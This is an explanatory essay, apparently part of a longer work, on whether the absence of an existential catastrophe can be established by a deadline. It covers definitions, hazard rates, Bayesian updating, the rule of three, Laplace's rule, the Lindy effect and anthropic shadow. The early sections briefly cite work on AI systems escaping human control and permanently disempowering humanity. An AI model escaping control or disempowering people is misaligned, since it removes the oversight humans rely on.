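# Can absence of an existential catastrophe be established within a fixed time horizon?

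## What it would mean to establish that a catastrophe will not happen

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but the term also covers an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. Some possible causes are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and others are human-made, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the possible causes and notes that an outcome this extreme would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. This leaves deep uncertainty about how likely any of them is.

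People still claim that particular catastrophes will not happen, and some have good evidence. An astronomer may report that no large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth this century. A physicist may argue that a particle collider cannot destroy the planet. In each case, somebody gathered the evidence over a limited period, and the claim covers time beyond that period.

What must be established depends on the period the claim covers and when it is assessed. Suppose the time horizon ends at a date T, such as the end of 2100. One can ask now whether an existential catastrophe will happen before T (the forecast to T), ask at T whether one has happened (the verdict at T), or ask at T whether one will happen later (the forecast beyond T). The two forecasts are obviously hard. The verdict is also hard for most kinds of existential catastrophe, because simply looking at the world at T would not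 settle it.

### The verdict at T

Extinction is easy to rule out at T, because anyone alive to ask the question knows it hasn't happened. Whether a collapse or dystopia is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens after T. A ruined civilisation counts only if humanity never rebuilds, and a world dictatorship only if it never falls. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper about AI systems escaping human control, uses the same criterion to separate existential from lesser disasters. In the existential kind, no action at any future time would let society recover. Nobody can check that by inspecting the world in 2100, because it is a claim about every future time.

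The definition of an existential catastrophe can make it impossible to establish by the deadline whether one has occurred. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters and AI specialists in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which meant world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or a population below one million, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. If output or population had fallen below these thresholds, people alive in 2100 could not know whether it would stay there long enough to count, and the answer might not be known until about the year 1,002,100.

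The same rule does give a quick answer in a thriving world. If billions of people are alive in 2100 and output is far above a trillion dollars, no collapse has begun, so under this rule no catastrophe has happened. But the answer is this simple because the rule excludes dystopias, and output could stay high under a tyranny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent human disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse, and notes that it need not begin with an acute disaster. If disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, one could already have happened in a world that is peaceful and prosperous at T.

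Perhaps a better definition would help. Hilary Greaves (2023) compares the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A definition based on extinction alone has to be limited to premature extinction, because the eventual heat death of the universe makes extinction certain. Even then, it misses cases that seem about as bad, such as a war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level. The usual alternative, from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, is the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves objects that if "potential" means the best future still possible, then hardly anything destroys it. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but with a chance of around 1% that someone overthrows it. This surely ought to count as an existential catastrophe, even though the best future is still possible.

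One could instead look at how things actually turn out, and call an event an existential catastrophe if it brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Then an observer just after the takeover can never be certain that a catastrophe has occurred, because the regime may yet turn out to be short-lived. Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. An event C qualifies if

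E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% but would accept 50%. She also adds a condition of permanence, so that the loss has to be spread across the whole future. Without it, a short burst of astronomical suffering would qualify even if life afterwards went back to normal.

On this definition, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape is a catastrophe from the day it takes over. If humanity does escape, it has had a catastrophe followed by an equally large piece of good fortune. So we can reach a verdict at T without waiting for the end of history, but only if someone at T knows whether the takeover is one that people can probably undo or one that they cannot. In another of Greaves's cases, *Secret lock-in*, AI technology has made a dictatorship permanent, and only its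 inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably goes on organising resistance for ever. If the secret did come out, the discovery would not itself be the catastrophe, because Greaves defines "if C" as what would follow were C to happen, with its causes held fixed. Learning of a disaster therefore does not count as the disaster, and a catastrophe can happen before T but be discovered only afterwards.

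In practice, most of the evidence people offer is for something narrower and easier to check, such as the absence of extinction, nuclear war, or an asteroid impact. That is fine as long as the conclusion is equally narrow.

### Hazard rates and survival

The basic number in a forecast is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Surviving a century means surviving each of its years, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability that no catastrophe happens in a period of length t is exp(−λt).

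Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give an example in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Suppose asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with probability 0.004 a year. Over 100 years, the expected number of strikes, λt, is 0.4, so the probability of no strike is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. A century without a strike is therefore likely, and it would be wrong to conclude from one that such strikes do not occur.

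If the rate varies from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces λt. If there are several hazards, their rates add up, so proving that one is negligible does not reduce the risk from the others. Under a constant rate, however low, the chance of survival eventually falls towards zero. At 0.004 a year, the chance of going 1,000 years without a catastrophe is about 2%. The forecast beyond T is favourable only if the rate falls fast enough that its total over all future time stays small, a condition known as existential security.

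A strike is also not by itself an existential catastrophe. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, made this point in a reply to the survey by Beard and colleagues. GCRI's summary of the reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, treats an existential catastrophe as any event above some minimum severity. Its probability therefore depends on how often the event happens and how likely it is to be that severe. Some studies set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation and others at extinction, so two figures for "existential risk" may not measure the same thing.

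Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), replying to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment*, raise the further worry that the term can be both normative and non-normative. Greaves, for example, holds that it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced humans. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the world at T and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

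### When silence is evidence

Evidence changes a forecast through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the prior, which is the probability someone gives to the hazard being real before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hazard is real, divided by its probability if the hazard is not real. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

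The rule implies that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, as long as the missing evidence would have been more likely to appear if the hazard were real. Its strength depends on how much more likely. When someone searches for a hazard, this depends mostly on the detection probability, the chance that the search finds the hazard if it is there.

Figures from Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the rule. They were looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the risk, and they describe a hypothetical sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%. The sceptic's crux is whether some development with a 20% chance of happening occurs. If it does, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41%. These figures imply that the sceptic thinks the development would occur about 67% of the time if a catastrophe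 were coming and about 20% of the time if not. Its absence is therefore 0.33/0.80, or about 0.41, times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, which lowers the odds of catastrophe from 1 to 99 to roughly 1 to 243. The absence of the development more than halves the estimated risk, but it is far from proof that a catastrophe will not happen.

In the companion example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and has a crux that would lower the estimate to 6.2%, again with a 20% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%, because the event would have been evidence of safety. Whether "nothing happened" is reassuring therefore depends on what each hypothesis led people to expect.

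Sometimes the ratio is close to 1, and seeing no sign of a catastrophe is very weak evidence against one. Citizens living under Greaves's secret dictatorship see grim conditions and a hopeful resistance. They would see the same if the regime were fragile, so they cannot learn whether it is from any number of such observations. The evidence is almost as weak for a hazard that gives no warning before it strikes. If asteroids arrive at a rate of 0.004 a year, a century without one is 0.67 times as probable as it would be if no such asteroids existed. Someone who began the century at even odds on the two hypotheses would end it still believing there was a 40% chance that the asteroids existed.

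That example also shows how much the answer depends on the starting point, or prior. In most of science the prior hardly matters, because new evidence keeps correcting it. Beard and colleagues point out that it matters far more for existential risk, where evidence is sparse.

### Confident of what?

Suppose a study concludes with 95% confidence that the hazard rate of some catastrophe is below 3% a year. The 3% is an upper bound, the highest hazard rate still compatible with the evidence at that confidence level. A high confidence level doesn't make the risk small. At 3% a year, the chance of surviving a century is exp(−3), or about 5%, so the study's evidence is compatible with about a 95% chance of catastrophe within 100 years.

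To keep the risk over a century to one in a thousand, the hazard rate would have to be about 0.00001 a year, some 3,000 times lower than the upper bound. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% on the same evidence would widen this gap, because the bound would rise to include rates that the weaker standard ruled out.

The opposite mistake is to derive a tiny upper bound on the probability and ignore the chance that the argument for it is wrong. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a catastrophe is practically impossible, but allows a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is 3% a year. At that rate, the probability of a catastrophe within a century is about 0.95. The overall probability is therefore about 0.05 × 0.95, a little under 5%, and practically all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

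The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. Beard and colleagues distinguish frequentist probability, which concerns how often things happen over many repetitions, from Bayesian probability, which concerns degrees of belief. A frequentist who reports 95% confidence that a rate is below 3% means that if the true rate were above 3%, evidence this favourable would turn up less than one time in twenty. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3% also requires a prior. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses separate terms for how probable an outcome is and for how far the evidence and expert agreement support the finding. Beard and colleagues reasonably present this as a model for the study of existential risk.

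How much confidence is enough depends on how much is at stake. Beard and colleagues open their survey with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than claims where less is at stake. Sagan was setting a standard for people who predict doom, but the stakes matter at least as much when someone claims that a catastrophe will not happen. Suppose a precaution costs c and removes a risk of losing L. On a plain expected-value calculation, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above c/L. A larger L lowers this threshold but doesn't change the probability of the loss. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost, skipping the precaution is justified only when the probability is below 1 in 10,000. Someone who is 99% sure of safety still gives the loss a probability of 1 in 100, which is 100 times that threshold.

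Several of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues reasoned this way. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The size of L is also disputed, because some theories of ethics don't treat the loss of future people as a loss to anyone, and Greaves notes that some writers doubt premature extinction would be bad at all. Some decisions don't need the calculation because, as GCRI observes, an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

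### Where the numbers come from

Beard and colleagues surveyed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods behind such claims into ten categories. They rated each method informally, on a scale from very low to high.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
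| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
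| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which is based on our position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. Beard and colleagues think such arguments give poor estimates but can help in choosing priors.

Extrapolation starts from the historical record, either by counting past events or by assuming a statistical distribution and using it to estimate the chance of an event larger than any so far. Where there is no record, a toy model multiplies the probabilities of the steps that would lead to the disaster. The arithmetic is clear, but the results can be unstable. Two sets of authors applied the same toy model to the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The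 historical record is also incomplete because of the anthropic shadow, which means that people cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have left no one alive to observe it.

Fault trees work backwards from a failure through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Bayesian networks do the same and can also handle failures that depend on one another, but when Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet applied them directly to existential risk. Adapted models draw on an established science. For example, astronomers use models of near-Earth objects to estimate the chance of an impact. Adapted models score highest in the table but are the hardest to build.

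The remaining five methods all rely on human judgement. The judgement may be one person's or an average of many people's, and some studies give more weight to people with a good record on other questions. In enhanced solicitation, experts answer in several rounds, often anonymously, and revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, but they work badly for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

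Baum noticed that the methods rated as giving better results are generally harder to use. The literature leans towards the easier methods. About 45% of the sources in the survey, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

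## How much an event-free record can show

The simplest evidence that something will not happen is that it has not happened so far. For example, nobody has attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon since August 1945, an event-free record of 81 years. Statisticians worked out most of the mathematics of such records for other purposes, such as drug safety, and largely agree about it. They disagree about what to believe before looking at the record, and with a record this short, much of the answer depends on that starting belief.

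### The rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand examined the problem in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, which also appears in Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, concerns a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a medical scan. None of the 167 patients who received it had a serious reaction. The true rate of serious reactions could still be above zero, and doctors need to know how high it could be without making zero reactions in 167 patients surprising.

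Suppose each trial has the same chance p of producing the event, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without an event is then (1 − p)^n. A higher p makes a clean record less likely, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which its chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to exp(−pn). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, pn is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n, or 1.8% for 167 patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule for any n above 30, and suggest that surgeons remember it when a colleague reports no complications.

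The same arithmetic applies to years. After 81 years without a nuclear attack, the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. If the rate were that high and stayed constant, the chance of at least one attack in the next century would be about 97.5%. So someone with only this record could not rule out, at that confidence level, a rate that makes an attack within 100 years nearly certain.

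Bounding the risk at 1% a century takes far longer. That limit is about 0.01% a year, and 3/n falls that low only after 30,000 event-free years, roughly six times as long as people have kept written records. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the required record grows to 46,000 years.

A nuclear attack, like an asteroid strike, need not be an existential catastrophe. Nuclear wars that permanently end civilisation are probably much rarer than nuclear attacks, but showing this requires evidence about how wars escalate and how they affect the food supply, which a count of years without an attack does not provide.

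It is easy to mistake an upper bound for an estimate. The true rate could be anywhere below 3.7%, and the record fits most of that range quite well:

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of 81 years without an attack | Chance of an attack in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

An event-free record can rule out high rates but is nearly useless for telling low rates apart. The probability of 81 years without a nuclear war is about 0.92 if the annual rate is 0.1% and 0.99 if it is 0.01%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.93. The difference between those rates still matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, because the risk over a century differs about tenfold.

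Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the chance of nuclear war at about 1.1% a year, including 0.38% for a war between the United States and Russia. The overall estimate is less than a third of the upper bound. At 1.1% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 41%, so the record gives little reason to think the estimate is too high.

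Some analysts use the upper bound as a cautious stand-in for the rate itself. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when bounds are combined. Suppose neither of two hazards has struck in 81 years. Adding their bounds gives a combined rate of 7.4% a year, but applying the rule directly to the pair, which has also produced no events in 81 years, gives 3.7%. Winkler and colleagues warn that such well-meant conservatism can backfire in decisions. They prefer that analysts put all the available information into a prior and then use the whole resulting distribution of probabilities.

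### Laplace's rule of succession

Turning the record into a forecast means averaging over the possible rates, which requires a prior. In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the classic one, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first observation.

If p is the yearly chance of the event, the chance of n quiet years is the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m quiet years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that n event-free years are followed by m more:

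(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1 this becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 81 years without a nuclear attack, the chance of one in the next year is 1/83, or 1.2%. The chance of another century without one is 82/182, or 45%. Setting m equal to n gives a little over one half, so a record of any length has about an even chance of lasting as long again.

To illustrate his rule of succession, Laplace took history to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, as Zabell (1989) recounts in *The Rule of Succession*. Critics mocked him for this, but he had immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. He meant the calculation only for a person who knows the number of past sunrises and nothing else, and nobody knows that little about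 nuclear weapons.

There is also a technical difficulty about what to count. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because their priors differ: before any observations, the first gives a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, and the second a chance of only 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of t more is

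1/(1 + t/T)

For the nuclear record this gives 45% for another century, practically the same as counting by years.

The uniform prior is harder to defend. If all yearly probabilities are equally likely, the true one has a 1% chance of being below 1%, and the chance of a first century without the event is 1/101. Almost nobody believes that about events that could end humanity. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the prior gives the range 0 to 0.0001 the same weight as the range 0.3456 to 0.3457, although many real processes produce an event only in rare cases. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* concludes that forecasters who use the rule will typically overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, because they start from a 50% chance in the first period.

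Sevilla and Erdil accept that their version has the same problem, and that it is worst when the event is expected to take a long time to arrive and the record is short. Most existential hazards fit that description. There is also no neutral prior to use instead. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, puts the chance of a nuclear attack next year at 0.6%, half of Laplace's figure.

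### The Lindy effect

Laplace's formula implies that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue, a pattern known as the Lindy effect. One popular explanation is that survivors get tougher, so their hazard rate falls with age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the pattern can arise even when the object itself doesn't change.

His example is a radioactive atom of an unknown kind. Its hazard rate k is constant, but the observer doesn't know what it is, and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum K. The chance that the atom survives to time t is the average of exp(−kt) over that range:

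S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), so doubling t halves the chance of survival. An atom that has lasted a time t therefore has an even chance of lasting another t. The observer's estimate of the hazard rate falls as 1/t, because each year without an event is stronger evidence against high rates than against low ones. For the nuclear record, the estimate is about 1.2% a year after 81 years. After 810 event-free years it would be about 0.12%, even if nobody had done anything in the meantime to make nuclear war less likely.

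Uncertainty about the yearly rate makes the risk over a century lower than simple compounding suggests. Johnston, in *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, criticises the habit of compounding an expert's figure for next year as if it were the known bias of a coin. If the figure is 5% a year, a forecaster who never revises it must give a century without nuclear war a 0.6% chance. In Johnston's model, a forecaster who starts at 5% and learns from each year without war gives it 17%. With more realistic inputs, this learning lowers the chance of war within the century from 76% to 57%, which is still high.

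A longer event-free record can keep adding substantial confidence in future survival only if the catastrophe rate might be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who is certain that the rate exceeds 0.1% a year can never put the chance of surviving another 693 years above 50%, however long the record grows. As their estimate approaches its limit, more event-free years barely change it.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar result without mentioning hazard rates. If the present is a random moment in something's total lifespan, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of that lifespan. In that case, its remaining lifespan is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For the period without a nuclear attack, this means between about 2 and 3,160 more years.

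Gott tested the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their predicted intervals. But *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* gives this kind of success little weight. Gott predicted that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, an interval so wide that anybody could have been right. The better test is whether the method's high probabilities for very long futures are believable, and for human institutions they generally are not.

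Ord similarly notes that if we guessed, in every year of every life, that a person's remaining years equal their age, exactly half the guesses would be too high and half too low. They would still be terrible guesses, giving a newborn no time and a 90-year-old another 90 years. Good calibration across many cases therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for a single case.

### When the hazard may not exist

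With Laplace's prior, no record can support the conclusion that an event will never happen. After n event-free trials, the probability that the next m will also be event-free is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated that after 100 favourable instances, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being favourable. De Morgan thought this result went against everyone's intuitions, and explained that people usually know more than the bare count. The result arises mathematically because a uniform prior over infinitely many rates gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

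For some hazards, the possibility that the event can never happen deserves some weight. A collider, for example, may be incapable of destroying the planet, in which case the hazard rate is zero. Suppose someone gives a 50% prior to a hazard rate of zero and 50% to a rate of 1% a year. A century without the event has probability 1 if the rate is zero and exp(−1), or 0.37, if it is 1%. After such a century, the probability that the rate is zero rises to 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Raising it to 99% takes about 460 years without the event, because the record must be 99 times as probable under a rate of zero as under a rate of 1%.

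The result depends heavily on the prior. Someone who starts out 10% confident that the rate is zero reaches 23% after an event-free century and needs about 680 years in all to reach 99%. Someone who starts at 90% reaches 96% after the century and needs about 240 years in all to reach 99%. The result depends even more on the alternative to a zero rate. If that alternative is 0.1% a year, the same century raises a 50% prior to only 52.5%, and reaching 99% takes 4,600 years.

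Nobody knows what the annual rate would be if the hazard were real, so the alternative to "never" should cover a range of rates. J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior of this kind in 1932, with 50% on "never" and the other 50% spread uniformly over all annual probabilities from 0 to 1, as in Laplace's rule. Under the uniform half of the prior, the average chance of n years without a catastrophe is 1/(n + 1), so such a record favours "never" by a factor of n + 1. The probability of "never" then becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99% after a century.

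That favourable result comes from comparison with a weak alternative hypothesis. Nearly all of the uniform half of the prior lies on yearly probabilities above 1%, and a century without an event is strong evidence against most of those. Wagenmakers and colleagues also work out variants in which the alternative favours rarer events. The table uses one of these, with an average of about 1% a year, and compares four priors on the same 100 event-free years.

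| Prior | Probability of "never" after 100 years | Years needed for 99% on "never" | Risk over the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all yearly probabilities (Laplace) | 0% | No number is enough | 50% |
| Half on zero, half on exactly 1% a year | 73% | 460 | 17% |
| Half on zero, half spread out with an average of about 1% | 67% | 9,800 | 11% |
| Half on zero, half uniform (Haldane) | 99% | 98 | 0.5% |

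The risk over the next century ranges from 50% to 0.5%, a hundredfold difference, and all of it comes from the priors.

Under the spread-out prior, it takes much longer to establish that a catastrophe will never happen than that it is unlikely to happen soon. The risk over the following century falls to 1% after 800 quiet years, but 99% confidence in "never" takes 9,800. This is because the alternative includes very low rates, under which a long quiet record is almost as likely as it is under "never". The 800-year figure is low largely because the prior starts with a 50% chance that there is no hazard at all. The rule of three doesn't assume this, so it requires 30,000 quiet years to bound the risk at the same 1%.

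One attraction of a mixed prior is that it limits the risk over any period, however long. A reader's comment on Johnston's post compares this to tossing a coin that has either two heads or a head and a tail, where tails means disaster. The probability of disaster can never exceed the probability that the coin has a tail. Likewise, if there is a 73% probability that the hazard rate is zero, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is at most 27%. Laplace's prior sets no such limit. But the mixed prior assumes a 50% probability that the hazard rate is zero, and justifying that assumption takes a reason to think the event impossible, which a count of years without the event cannot provide.

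### What the calculations take for granted

All these calculations apply a rate learned from the past to the future, which requires stationarity, the assumption that the process producing the events does not change over time. The rule of three bounds the average rate from 1945 to 2026 at 3.7% a year even if the rate varied, because the chance of an event-free record depends only on the sum of the yearly rates. Applying that bound to 2027 does require stationarity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example of how badly such extrapolation can fail. By Laplace's rule, a ten-year-old child has an 11/12 chance of living another year, and an 80-year-old man has a better chance, 81/82. If a hazard grows as weapons spread or technology improves, a long event-free record could be falsely reassuring in the same way.

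The calculation also assumes that the years are independent, given the rate. If one lasting condition, such as the balance of power between two states, settled the outcome for the whole period since 1945, the 81 years amount to a single trial. Solving the equation above with n = 1 then gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance of an attack in a period of that kind. The effective number of trials is presumably somewhere between 1 and 81. The record of wars and near misses may help to narrow that range, which can't be done by counting the years without an attack.

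The choice of when to start the count can also distort the result. The nuclear record begins just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and an analyst who picks the starting date because of an event shouldn't count that event as a random observation. Sevilla and Erdil suggest leaving it out. For a record that starts with one event and contains no others, their formula again gives 1/(1 + t/T), so the forecast probability of another century without an attack remains 45%.

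Finally, the bound assumes that someone would have noticed any event. If observers detect only a fraction d of events, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn), so a hazard that people notice half the time needs a record twice as long for the same bound. For a nuclear attack on a city, d is practically 1, but a small accidental release from a laboratory might be mistaken for a natural outbreak. No record can include an event that would have left nobody alive to keep it (the anthropic shadow).

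## Humanity's survival as evidence

The nuclear record is far shorter than the 30,000 event-free years needed to bound a risk at 1% a century, but the record for natural hazards is much longer. *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and epidemics, which looks like strong evidence that no natural disaster will kill everyone this century. The main objection is that we could not have observed any other outcome.

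### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival to bound the risk of extinction from natural causes. Humanity's survival time reflects all natural hazards at once, including those nobody has thought of. Estimating how likely each hazard is to kill everybody and adding up the results could miss the unknown hazards, and the individual estimates are very uncertain.

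They assume that the hazard rate μ is constant, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species reasonably well. The chance of surviving for a time t is then exp(−μt). They compare this chance at different rates with its value at a baseline rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly survive 200,000 years. Survival that long would be a tenth as probable as at the baseline if the rate were 1 in 87,000 a year, and a millionth as probable if it were 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

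A longer record gives a tighter bound, and there are several places to start counting.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that makes survival a tenth as probable | Yearly rate that makes survival a millionth as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
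| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year gives a 0.7% chance of extinction over a century, and a rate of 1 in 87,000 gives about 0.1%. So for natural extinction, unlike nuclear war, past survival alone can support high confidence about the next hundred years. It supports much less confidence about the distant future, because even a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year would mean a 68% chance of extinction within a million years.

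The tenth and the millionth are likelihood ratios, so turning them into probabilities requires a prior. But the prior matters much less here than it did for the nuclear record. Someone choosing between the baseline and a rate of 1 in 14,000 would need prior odds of a million to one in favour of the higher rate to end up at even odds.

The figure for the whole genus deserves less weight than the others. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and every species of *Homo* except ours has died out. The survival of *Homo* for two million years therefore bounds the chance of losing all human species, which is lower than the chance of losing a particular one. Mammal extinction rates are another reason for caution. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report is about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species, which is far below 1 in 14,000 but above 1 in 870,000.

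Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found that their bound fits how long other human species survived and how often disasters occur. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

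By one estimate, supervolcanoes produce an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres every 17,000 years on average. If most of these eruptions could kill everyone, humanity would have been extremely lucky to survive. Evidence from Toba, in Sumatra, suggests that most could not. Its eruption 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years, yet people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

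The bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined. It does not apply to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence, which our ancestors did not face. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If such a war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000.

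Some natural hazards have also changed, since modern travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The bound still helps a little, because anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

The bound applies only to extinction. Civilisation did not exist for most of those 200,000 years, so they provide little evidence about how often a natural disaster would cause it to collapse unrecoverably.

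### Could anyone have observed anything else?

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that survival is much weaker evidence than it looks. Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years, but this does not show that events capable of sterilising a planet are extremely rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have escaped such events. Even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be on a lucky planet with a long quiet past, and they would be wrong to expect the luck to continue. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

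The astronomer Milan Ćirković put numbers on the worry with a toy model. In Ćirković (2007), *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, a huge eruption has probability P of happening in a given period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eruption happened, given that we are here, is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. Eruptions happen in half of all periods, but survivors should expect traces of one in only 9% of past periods. Ćirković calls the ratio of these figures, here 5.5, the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the record would be most misleading about the deadliest events.

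Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. They concluded that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate how often catastrophes that leave no observers happen. In their view, nobody should trust a probability drawn from the historical record when the event in question would be sure to kill everyone. If they are right, 200,000 years of survival is much weaker evidence of low extinction risk than it seems.

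### The date of the Earth's formation

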